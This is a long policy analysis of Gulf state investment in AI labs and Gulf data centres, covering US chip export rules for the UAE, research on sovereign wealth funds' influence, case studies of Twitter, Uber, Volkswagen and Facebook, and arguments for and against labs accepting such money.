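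The commercial incentives that make a shutdown unlikely are a weaker protection against theft of model weights. A government that closes a data centre immediately loses its tenants' trust, but it may lose nothing by copying a model if nobody finds out.

### The bargain with Washington

The UAE got access to advanced American chips by promising things Washington wanted. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Two months earlier, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years.

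The limits on chips have loosened quickly since then. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would allow the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Commerce Department's first big approvals for the Gulf companies, in November 2025, were much smaller. They allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At the power per chip of Humain's latest order, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, little more than half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

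For the UAE, Washington then largely replaced the system of counting chips. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets approved buyers import them without a licence and sets no limit on the number:

| Buyer | Access since July 2026 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
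| G42 and its cloud arm, Core42 | No licence needed | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless Washington acts |
| OpenAI, xAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple | No licence needed | Covers their subsidiaries |
| MGX | Licence needed | Commerce intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed | Can apply to join the approved list |

Anthropic is not on the list, but it could rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are on it. Bans on certain users and uses still apply to everyone.

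The change removed one of the best ways to protect a site. When Commerce approves each shipment, it can require locks, inspections or staffing rules, and refuse the next shipment if the buyer doesn't comply. The July rule sets no such security requirements for data centres, though some may still exist in the 2025 agreement between the two governments.

Saudi imports of advanced chips, unlike the UAE's, need US licences under the November 2026 export rule. So xAI could fill a data centre in Abu Dhabi with these chips without US permission, but would need permission for the Saudi data centre that Humain promised it.

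#### Did the money buy it?

Abu Dhabi has obtained more from Washington than from any lab's board. MGX has no known seat on one, but a federal regulation now names it for favourable treatment, and the Emirati armed forces can now buy, without a licence, advanced chips that required one until July 2026.

It is harder to know how much of this came from capital. The rule mentions Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at more than $1 trillion, but it also credits the UAE with a key role in the American campaign against Iran. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in 2025 and later spoke of nearly $1 trillion but did not win an exemption, which suggests that money alone was not enough.

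Private business with the President's family is another possible explanation. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had paid for its Binance stake with the Trump-linked stablecoin. Senator Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. The overlap between private business and policy justifies her request, but the UAE's military help and large investment pledges could also explain the decision.

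It is also unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Some of the investment would probably have come anyway. MGX had good reason to buy into American AI companies, as its paper profit on Anthropic shows, and a government that rewards an investor for a profitable purchase may get nothing in return.

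### What Washington can withhold

Foreign companies traditionally lose bargaining power once they have built something they cannot move. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, but afterwards the host government can raise taxes because the company cannot move the mine.

At Stargate UAE the positions are partly reversed, because Emirati companies are putting their money into a fixed site while OpenAI can still leave. Unlike a mine, a data centre needs new equipment every few years to stay competitive. The UAE therefore needs Washington to keep allowing chip sales long after the first chips arrive.

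G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval, which would give Washington an early chance to reconsider. The rule does not define the phrase. Moving the headquarters to the United States would give American courts more authority over the companies, but it would not move their data centres or necessarily change their owners.

Critics also worry that the UAE could rent out its computers to China, as Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* a few days after the July rule took effect. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring a licence for chips going into any data centre in the world that provides substantial computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is low, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or face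 restrictions on future exports, according to Morrison Foerster. Enforcement will be difficult because a Chinese customer can rent through a company registered elsewhere.

Software gives American companies some further leverage. Nvidia could stop updates and support if Washington ordered it to, and OpenAI could stop serving its models. But Washington cannot switch off delivered chips remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches". The chips would also keep running models that anyone can download. A cut-off would hurt mainly by blocking the next generation of hardware.

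The most valuable thing the United States could withhold from the UAE is military protection. American forces use Al Dhafra Air Base near Abu Dhabi, and the UAE relies heavily on American equipment to shoot down missiles. Washington would be reluctant to threaten to withdraw that protection over a dispute about a data centre, because it needs the base too. The Emiratis know this, so they can take some risks on smaller matters.

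### What the war did to the sites

Governments other than the host can also shut down a Gulf data centre. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

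In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, which Iran had attacked during the war. This location lets American forces help guard the campus, but it also makes the campus more exposed to attack.

Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities are revising the plan. Four of them said the UAE would probably spread the 5 gigawatts over several sites instead of one campus. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase is likely to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Al Eqtisadiah reported that construction continued through the war, with measures to protect the workers.

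A lab will keep more backup capacity outside a country where missiles might hit its servers, which would also protect it from pressure by the host. But several buried sites would give the host more leverage than one campus, because American staff would find them harder to watch, especially if some also held Emirati military systems.

### Are the deals binding the Gulf to America?

Supporters argue that the Gulf states were going to build data centres anyway and that it is better for these to run on American chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this case in 2025, warning that a refusal would push the region towards China. On the Emirati side, Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the UAE's new export status also improves security, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

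The argument depends on whether China was a realistic alternative supplier of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. That is less than half of what the UAE alone hoped to import annually. Washington could therefore probably have demanded more for its chips in 2025, though China would become a more realistic alternative if its production grew.

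Critics worry more about where the computers are than about who made them. Stargate UAE would have about a tenth of the capacity that OpenAI and its partners first planned in the United States, so even losing it completely would leave most of the planned capacity in the United States. A finished 5-gigawatt campus would be more serious, because it would be among the largest concentrations of AI computing anywhere, and an absolute monarchy would control its land and power supply.

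Responsible Statecraft, a magazine whose publisher favours a less military foreign policy, objects to the close partnership between the Gulf states and the United States in *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). The article argues that Washington made hosting and funding data centres a "loyalty test" and then made them useful to the American military, which gave Iran a reason to attack them. Iran might have hit prominent American businesses anyway, but a closer partnership makes it harder for a Gulf state to stay out of an American war.

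The two sides are partly talking about different computers, some run by American companies and others owned by the Emirati government. If OpenAI or Microsoft runs a site in Abu Dhabi, it can monitor how customers use its models and cut off those who break its rules. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the first gigawatt to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, which would make the state depend on American suppliers. The argument that data centres bind the Emirates to America is strongest for these sites. But the Emirati government can use chips it owns to run any model it can obtain, for surveillance or war as well as for hospitals, without an American company's approval. The July rule allows both kinds of purchase and does not limit how much of the capacity the government can own.

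## What have autocracies done with stakes in other Western companies?

Autocracies have mostly held their shares in Western companies quietly and tried to make money. Some have also obtained board seats or business for their own economies. The two most serious known abuses at companies they had invested in, Saudi spying at Twitter and Russian propaganda on Facebook, did not depend on owning shares. Economists studying thousands of purchases by sovereign wealth funds have found signs of political influence, but they mostly measured share prices and profits, which are poor measures of what a company was willing to say or build.

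### Do politics decide what the funds buy?

Sovereign wealth funds invest differently when politicians help run them. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their management made 45 per cent of their investments at home, compared with 31 per cent for the others. They also tended to buy into industries where share prices were high relative to profits, and those valuations did worse over the following year. Funds that relied on outside managers showed the opposite pattern.

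Bernstein and colleagues could not tell whether the politicians caused the difference. A government that wants to prop up local companies might both put ministers in charge of its fund and invest the money domestically. Either way, the finding suggests a risk of wasteful domestic investment more than of interference in foreign companies.

Evidence is mixed on whether politics influences sovereign wealth funds' foreign purchases. *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) used a two-step statistical model to separate the choice of country from the amount invested. It found that funds preferred countries with which their own governments had weaker relations, though relations mattered less for the amount. *Determinants of Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment in Private Equity*, which covers 50 funds and 903 companies, reports a similar pattern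 for purchases of private companies. But *Are Sovereign Wealth Funds' Investments Politically Biased?* finds that the funds' choices do not differ greatly from those of ordinary mutual funds.

The Gulf monarchies are American partners, so their investment in the labs does not fit the pattern of buying stakes in countries where relations are weak. It can also be explained without politics, since investors of every kind wanted the same shares.

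### Do state investors interfere once they own shares?

State funds rarely take board seats abroad. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, studied 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 funds between 1980 and 2012. The funds appointed directors in under 7 per cent of their foreign deals, while comparable private investors did so in 29 per cent of theirs. The sample includes several Gulf funds, among them QIA and Mubadala, which now have direct or indirect links to the labs:

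| Fund | Purchases studied | Average stake | Purchases with a board seat | Political control (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar Investment Authority | 66 | 11% | 10% | 3 |
| Mubadala | 16 | 34% | None | 2.5 |
| International Petroleum Investment Company (Abu Dhabi) | 28 | 24% | 18% | 3 |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | 26 | 9% | 4% | 3 |
| Norway's Government Pension Fund | 402 | 0.3% | None | 0 |

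Most of the scores for political control come from a 2008 assessment of who sets each fund's strategy and chooses its investments. That assessment left out the petroleum company, so the researchers gave it the highest score themselves. Mubadala, which merged with the petroleum company in 2017, took no board seats despite buying about a third of the average target. Rose writes in *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* that in the United States, sovereign funds other than Norway's take almost no part in how companies are run.

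Stock market investors are still somewhat wary of state investors. Bortolotti and colleagues measured how much a company's share price outperformed the market in the three days around the announcement that an investor had bought a stake. The average gain was 0.84 per cent for a sovereign fund and 4.82 per cent for a private investor. Much of the gap arose because sovereign funds chose different companies and bought smaller stakes, but 1.31 percentage points remained after the researchers allowed for this. The shortfall was greater when a politically controlled fund bought a large stake, and when a fund took a board seat. Over the next three years, profitability and sales growth at companies with sovereign fund investment also fell relative to companies that private investors had bought into.

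A follow-up, *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019), put the shortfall at 1.57 points for funds from autocracies and 1.12 points for funds from democracies. Funds from autocracies could reduce their shortfall by buying small stakes and avoiding control. But they were less likely than funds from democracies to keep politicians out of their own management, and there was some evidence that they appointed directors more often.

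A lower share price reflects what other investors expected. They may have feared meddling that never came, or that a state fund would be too cautious to challenge bad managers. The pattern for board seats and large stakes fits the fear of meddling better, but the price could have fallen for either reason even if no government asked for anything political.

Some researchers find that sovereign wealth funds are more active. *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010), whose main analysis covers 227 investments and 45 sales, found that slightly more than half of the companies had at least one event suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing them. These events include ordinary business with other companies in the fund's portfolio, so political interference must be rarer. *Friends or Foes?* (2008), which examines 163 announcements, finds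 no significant change in profitability, growth or governance over three years.

Passive investors can also do harm, because managers have more freedom when a shareholder does not monitor them. *The corporate governance consequences of small shareholdings* (Chen, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2022) followed listed companies from 43 countries between 2002 and 2015. After a foreign sovereign fund bought a stake, a company's governance score fell by 3.4 per cent on average relative to companies without such an investor. Only small stakes had this effect, and it was stronger when the fund's home country had weaker legal institutions than the company's. This implies that a silent Gulf shareholder in an AI lab may strengthen the founders' position.

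### Can a stake of 1 per cent change a company's politics?

The most direct evidence that small shareholders can influence a company's politics comes from American asset managers. *Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025) studied donations by political action committees, through which American companies support candidates. After an investor bought more than 1 per cent of a company, the company's committee became 31 per cent more likely to give to a politician the investor's committee supported.

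To test whether investors were choosing companies that already shared their politics, Bertrand and colleagues looked at index funds, which have to buy a company's shares when it joins an index such as the S&P 500. They found the same shift. They also found that the companies' giving changed more than the investors' did. The effect was larger after an investor gained a board seat, and in years when managers faced contentious shareholder votes and needed allies.

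MGX probably owns between 1.5 and 3 per cent of Anthropic, which is above the threshold in this research. But Anthropic's managers need MGX's votes much less, because the founders can win most general votes on their own, as Musk can at SpaceX. The study shows that a small holding can matter politically, but the mechanism behind this is weak at these labs.

There is less evidence about state investors. *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) found that American companies gave more to election campaigns after a sovereign fund invested in them. The Smith School of Business in Canada pointed out that this may surprise analysts who regard the funds as passive investors. Sovereign funds also preferred companies that were already politically active, so some of the increase might have happened without the investment. It is also unclear from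 the donations whether the companies were pursuing their own interests or those of their new shareholders.

Full ownership has clearer effects. According to *How foreign multinationals benefit from acquiring domestic firms* (2025), American companies tend to keep their political connections after a foreign takeover and to lobby more on trade, intellectual property and telecommunications. But the study covered multinational buyers in general, and no Gulf investor is close to taking over a lab.

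#### Business in return for capital

States can also influence a company by rewarding it. *The Impact of Foreign Government Investments* (Sojli and Wah Tham, 2011) found that American companies rose in value after sovereign funds invested in them, and that the rise was larger for companies that received more government-related contracts from the fund's country. Shareholders gain from such contracts, so managers have a good commercial reason to stay on friendly terms with that country's government.

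Mubadala announced in 2009 that it owned about 0.6 per cent of General Electric. In 2010 the two companies put equal capital into a new finance business, partly to develop Abu Dhabi's financial sector and train its citizens. Bortolotti and colleagues think General Electric agreed to this in return for Mubadala's investment, and that this hurt its other shareholders somewhat. The 2008 crisis had badly damaged General Electric's finance arm, so a rich partner would have been more welcome. Mubadala's shares may therefore have mattered less than the money it put into the joint business.

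Chinese acquisitions are the best-studied case of states seeking technology. *China's Global Ownership* (Bai, Ke and colleagues, 2025) traced the owners of 161,773 companies between 2012 and 2021. Companies with new Chinese owners spent 6.8 per cent more on research than similar companies but did not produce more patents. The gains may have gone to China instead. Chinese state-owned companies' own patents nearly tripled after a first foreign acquisition in a developed country, but hardly changed after one elsewhere.

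This last comparison is only descriptive, and a state company able to buy a Western rival may already have been expanding its research. Most of the buyers were operating companies with engineers who could use what they learned. MGX is an investment company, but its chairman also chairs G42, which has such engineers. Ordinary shares in Anthropic give neither company access to the lab's methods.

### Four cases

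The best-known cases involve larger stakes than Gulf investors probably hold in the labs, and in two of them the investor had board seats:

| Company | Investor | Size of the stake | Formal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding | About 5% in 2015 | Ordinary votes |
| Uber | PIF | About 5% in 2016 | One board seat |
| Volkswagen | QIA | 17% of the votes | Two of 20 seats on the supervisory board |
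| Facebook and Twitter | Russian state companies, through funds tied to Yuri Milner | Part of the funds' holdings, which peaked above 8% of Facebook and 5% of Twitter | No board seats |

#### Twitter

Saudi Arabia had spies inside Twitter while Prince Alwaleed was one of the company's largest shareholders. He and Kingdom Holding first invested $300 million in 2011. By October 2015 they owned more of Twitter than Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive.

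According to American prosecutors, an official close to Mohammed bin Salman had meanwhile recruited two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo, who handled relations with public figures in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of Saudi dissidents. He fled to Saudi Arabia after Twitter confronted him. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

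There is no public evidence that the shares played any part. Prosecutors did not accuse Alwaleed or his company, and shareholders have no right to see users' data. Alwaleed was an unlikely agent for the Crown Prince, whose government detained him two years later. Bribery was also a far cheaper way to get the data, since the known payments to Abouammo were roughly a thousandth of what Alwaleed paid for his first Twitter shares.

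It is harder to rule out that the stake affected how Twitter responded. In December 2015 the company warned some users that state-backed hackers might have targeted them, without naming Saudi Arabia, and six months later Dorsey met Mohammed bin Salman. But Twitter also had many Saudi users, and it may have kept quiet to protect the criminal investigation.

When Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, Alwaleed publicly rejected the price, and Musk replied by asking about Saudi Arabia's views on press freedom. Musk evidently saw a problem with having a Saudi shareholder, but he accepted Alwaleed's support a few weeks later, when Alwaleed agreed to keep his shares and back the takeover. US Treasury officials later took an interest in the takeover.

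#### Uber

PIF's investment in Uber is the clearest example of a shareholder relationship affecting what an executive said. The fund paid $3.5 billion in June 2016, and its head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board. This gave PIF a say on the board but not control of the company. PIF presented the deal as part of Saudi Arabia's plan to create jobs and depend less on oil. A year later, other investors forced out Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick.

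In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, withdrew from an investment conference in Riyadh that month. But in a television interview a year later, while Al-Rumayyan was still on Uber's board, Khosrowshahi called the killing "a mistake" and compared it to the fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He also defended Al-Rumayyan as a constructive director. After a public outcry, he said he had been wrong and that the murder should not be forgiven or forgotten.

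Nobody has shown that PIF asked him to say this. He was answering questions about a colleague and a large shareholder, and people often defend those they work with. Amodei called this sort of influence soft power, and it needs no instruction from Riyadh. Its effect was brief because the remark was so shocking that letting it stand would have hurt Uber more than retracting it. A chief executive who declined to discuss Saudi Arabia would have faced much less pressure to explain himself.

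Uber did not end the relationship. Al-Rumayyan kept his seat until 2023, when another PIF official replaced him.

#### Volkswagen

Qatar has far more formal power at Volkswagen than any Gulf fund has at an AI lab, but it is still the junior partner. The Porsche and Piëch families' holding company has about 53 per cent of the votes, and the German state of Lower Saxony has 20 per cent. Qatar built up its stake in 2009, when Porsche had run into debt trying to take over Volkswagen.

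The most important decisions at Volkswagen need more than 80 per cent of the votes cast, so Lower Saxony can block them alone. Qatar can't, because even if every small shareholder stayed away, its 17 per cent would become only 18.8 per cent of the votes cast. Qatar's two seats on the 20-member board give it information and a say in choosing executives, but it needs other members' support to win a vote.

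Qatar's known aims have been commercial. In 2019 Volkswagen and QIA agreed to develop a self-driving electric shuttle service for Doha, and QIA was a major buyer when Volkswagen listed its Porsche sports-car business in 2022. As in the General Electric deal, the shuttle plan involved a company working with its shareholder on a project in the shareholder's country. It was also a plausible business decision for a carmaker that wanted to test driverless vehicles.

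Volkswagen's best-known silence on human rights concerned China, which was not one of its main shareholders. In 2019 Herbert Diess, then its chief executive, told the BBC he was not aware of the detention camps in Xinjiang, where the company had a factory. Volkswagen sold about two-fifths of its cars in China and made them there with state-owned partners, so it had a strong reason to avoid offending Beijing regardless of who owned its shares.

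#### Facebook and Twitter

Russian state money reached Facebook and Twitter through Yuri Milner, a Russian-born investor whose firm first bought Facebook shares in 2009. Leaked documents known as the Paradise Papers showed in 2017 that the state-controlled bank VTB had put $191 million into a Milner fund that bought Twitter shares. A subsidiary of the state gas company Gazprom had financed an offshore company with an interest in his Facebook investment. Milner denied that the investments were political.

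The investors' formal rights were very weak. Milner did not ask for a seat on Facebook's board, and his firm let Mark Zuckerberg vote its shares. So if the Russian money had any effect on control of Facebook, it strengthened the American founder. The Russian state companies' only known gain was a financial return.

Milner's firm had sold its Facebook shares by the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used fake accounts to spread divisive posts, which Facebook estimated may have reached 126 million Americans. The agency also spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements. Anyone with a credit card could have bought those advertisements, and owning part of Facebook would not have made the operation easier.

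### How far do the cases transfer to the labs?

The lessons about formal power apply least to the AI companies. A Gulf fund with 1 or 2 per cent of Anthropic, or 0.25 per cent of SpaceX, has a smaller stake than PIF had in Uber and faces much stronger founders. Facebook is the closest match because Zuckerberg already dominated it, and he ended up with the investors' votes. The research on share prices is also of little use for judging a lab that is still private, such as OpenAI, because most of it covers listed companies before 2016.

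AI labs resemble the earlier companies more closely in their need for capital. General Electric and Porsche dealt with Gulf investors when they were short of money, and Uber was making large losses when PIF invested. OpenAI is in a similar position, although it has more alternatives. A lab that also wants land, power and government customers in the Gulf has more to gain from pleasing an investor than Twitter or Facebook had.

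The labs differ from all four companies because their technology is more valuable to a state. A state could use stolen model weights for surveillance or weapons research, whereas Uber had little that Saudi Arabia's security services needed. The Twitter case suggests that a government seeking the weights would look for an engineer with access, and it could afford to offer far more than $300,000. An investment might help by giving officials ordinary reasons to visit a lab and meet its staff, but the Saudi recruiters did not need such reasons to reach Twitter's employees.

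Influence over the answers a lab's models produce is more like influence over a newspaper, and Britain limits foreign states' ownership of newspapers by law. Users wrote the political speech on Twitter and Facebook, but a few managers at a lab can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get about a government. An investor could benefit from a small change that no user notices.

#### What the record leaves out

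Judging state investors by famous cases such as Twitter and Uber would exaggerate how often something goes wrong. Journalists write about a Saudi director after a murder, but seldom about a sovereign fund that holds shares for ten years and then sells them. QIA alone made 66 of the purchases in the research on share prices, and hardly any became a scandal.

The public record can also understate investors' influence, because successful influence may never become public. Many sovereign funds publish little about their activities (Carnegie India, 2024), and a company has no reason to announce that it dropped a critical report to please a shareholder.

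If there are no reports that a lab has made concessions to an investor, that is good evidence against a public change of policy or a new board seat, but poor evidence against a cancelled report or a softened sentence, which outsiders are less likely to learn about. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a lab has made some concession. If outsiders would learn of it 80 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 5 per cent. If they would learn of it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

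Researchers could narrow this gap by looking at what the labs publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both report on governments and other groups that misuse their models. A study could count how often the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar appear in those reports before and after their investments, and compare this with countries that have similar records of surveillance but own no shares. Researchers could also ask successive models the same questions about Gulf politics. A change that appeared only for the investors' countries could result from sales to their governments rather than from the investments, but it would still be better evidence than another famous case.

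## Should labs take the money, and which limits would work?

A lab with many other investors can justify taking a small, passive Gulf stake. This is harder to justify if the same government is also the lab's landlord, its customer and the largest investor in its next round. The most useful limits would cap how much of a lab's new money and computing power can come from any one state. Limits on voting rights are easier to write but achieve less, because Gulf funds already hold few votes.

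### The case for refusing

Anthropic refused Saudi money in March 2024, when FTX's administrators were selling their 8 per cent stake in the lab. Its executives cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*, which relayed a CNBC report. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reported that Anthropic was not running the sale, but its founders had the right to reject buyers.

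The refusal did not extend to every autocracy, since Abu Dhabi's Mubadala became the largest buyer in the same sale. A lab can reasonably judge governments one at a time, and the UAE may have looked like a smaller security risk than Saudi Arabia. But the UAE's record on political rights is only slightly better than Saudi Arabia's, and Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained why the two were treated differently.

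The broader argument for refusal comes from Amodei's writing. In a 2024 essay, he called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and wrote that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, supports this view by arguing that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse. AI could do much of the surveillance and censorship instead. Someone who believes this has good reason not to make an autocracy richer or give it a voice in a leading lab.

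The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard because MGX joined its $65 billion funding round two weeks after the paper appeared. Tokson, the law professor, told the magazine that the Emirati stake made the company's case against authoritarianism look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere belief. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

The charge is partly fair. The paper is mainly about China, which Anthropic singles out as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench itself. That focus is reasonable because China, unlike the UAE, has strong labs. But Anthropic also expressed concern about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". That concern should cover the UAE too, since its government can now buy advanced chips without a licence.

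But MGX's shares do not give Abu Dhabi that access to Claude. MGX's $20 billion gain also makes little difference to the regime's power, since it adds little more than 1 per cent to the more than $1.5 trillion that Abu Dhabi's state funds already manage. The better argument for refusing the money is that an investor, however rich it already is, might gain influence over what a lab says and does.

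### The case for accepting

Amodei argued in his 2025 memo that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. Giving Abu Dhabi some soft power might be acceptable if the alternative is a less careful lab taking the lead or a Chinese lab catching up.

Gulf money probably helps American labs compete with each other more than it helps America stay ahead of China. Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and identifies chips as the main constraint. It also says American labs have a "colossal capital advantage". When chips are scarce, a lab with more money mostly outbids other American buyers. Over several years, the money may add some chips, because higher demand could persuade manufacturers to build more factories.

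A second argument is that investment ties the Gulf to the United States. If MGX has about $25 billion in Anthropic, it loses money when a Chinese competitor takes Anthropic's customers. But a fund can also own Chinese companies, and it can sell listed shares within weeks or months. Shares alone create a much weaker tie than the UAE's need for American chips.

Supporters have a stronger case when they argue that small stakes bring no control. The funds generally answer worries about their influence by pointing to the Santiago Principles, the voluntary code that QIA reports on. Rose explains that, under the code, a fund should use its ownership rights in ways that protect the financial value of its investment and disclose its general approach to voting. That would discourage a fund from voting against a company's interests, but it offers no useful guidance on private conversations with a founder.

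Amodei was more enthusiastic about selling to the region than about taking its investment. Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* that Amodei's memo called commercial sales there a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres in the Gulf and enforced its acceptable use rules. This seems to underestimate the influence customers can have. A government that buys a great deal of Claude could threaten to stop buying, just as an investor could threaten to stop investing.

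On balance, labs have a good case for accepting Gulf money when the stake is small and other investors could replace it. Anthropic met both conditions by late 2026. The case is harder to make for OpenAI's autumn round, when the lab wanted both money and computing power from the UAE.

### Who else has power over a lab?

Refusing Gulf money would leave a lab exposed to people and organisations with far more power over it:

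| Holder | Stake or votes | Main source of power | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 82% of votes at SpaceX, at least 50.1% of general votes at Anthropic | Votes | Few at SpaceX, the Trust at Anthropic |
| Technology companies | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% of Anthropic | Chips and cloud computing | Non-voting shares, competition law |
| US government | 5% discussed | Regulation and contracts | Courts, Congress and elections |
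| Gulf funds | MGX probably 1.5–3% of Anthropic | Future funding and hosting | Other investors, US export controls |

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors he most fears will misuse AI to seize or hold power. China's Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. This ranking makes the US government a greater danger than the UAE's. Amodei supports giving democracies powerful AI, but he worries that a government could get around the usual checks because so few people are needed to operate it.

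#### An American stake

The US government may become a shareholder too. OpenAI executives suggested giving it 5 per cent of the company, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation, that stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, probably more than any Gulf investor's holding in a lab. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent too, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). By early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, a source told Reuters.

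The stated purpose of US government stakes in AI companies is to share the profits of AI with the public. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that could pay American households, and that President Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 per cent. No legal mechanism existed for any of this when *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) described the plans, and they may need an act of Congress.

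A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it gently, as Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs might want the government to own a stake, as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Such a stake could give the company influence over the state. The same could happen in Abu Dhabi, where MGX's profits give the government a reason to help Anthropic and OpenAI win customers.

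A 5 per cent stake would add little to the power Washington already has, which includes export controls that no shareholder with a few per cent of the votes could impose. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put such controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns about their safeguards, then lifted them.

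Special rights would matter more than the size of a stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the American company gave the U.S. government a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. Deutscher reported that it was unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI companies. A golden share in a lab could let a president block or delay the release of a model, even if the government owned almost none of the company.

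### Does the investor's regime matter if its stake is small?

Norway or Abu Dhabi, with 2 per cent of the votes, would be outvoted by Anthropic's founders at a general meeting. But the two investors differ in what they might ask for in private, who could find out, and what else their governments can offer or threaten.

If Norway's pension fund wanted a company to change a report, the country's parliament and newspapers could ask why. An official who had pressured a lab to protect a minister could lose his job. The UAE has no free press or opposition party to ask such questions. Anthropic has similarly argued, about governments' use of AI, that accountability to the public provides checks on powerful technology.

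Autocracies are also more likely to want some things a lab can quietly provide, such as the limits on speech planned for OpenAI's Emirati chatbot. A democratic government might also want a chatbot to give favourable answers about it, but its citizens could publicise the request and a court might stop it.

The most important difference is that Sheikh Tahnoon could put pressure on a lab in several ways. If a lab refuses investment from MGX, which he chairs, it has to consider how he might respond as chairman of G42 or as the UAE's national security adviser.

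Labelling investors "democratic" or "autocratic" would miss some of this. Sajwani, the private Dubai businessman, comes from the same autocracy as MGX but does not run its security services or its AI campus. A US president can also combine several tools, since his officials regulate AI, buy it for the armed forces and control chip exports. Unlike an autocrat, he faces courts, Congress and voters who can stop him, although they may act slowly.

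### What Britain did about newspapers

Britain has already set limits on foreign state investors in companies that shape public opinion. The rules grew out of a dispute over the *Daily Telegraph*, a conservative newspaper that the Barclay family put up for sale in 2023 to pay its debts. A consortium, RedBird IMI, tried to take it over. The consortium combined the American firm RedBird Capital Partners with money from Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the vice president of the UAE, according to Fortune (2026).

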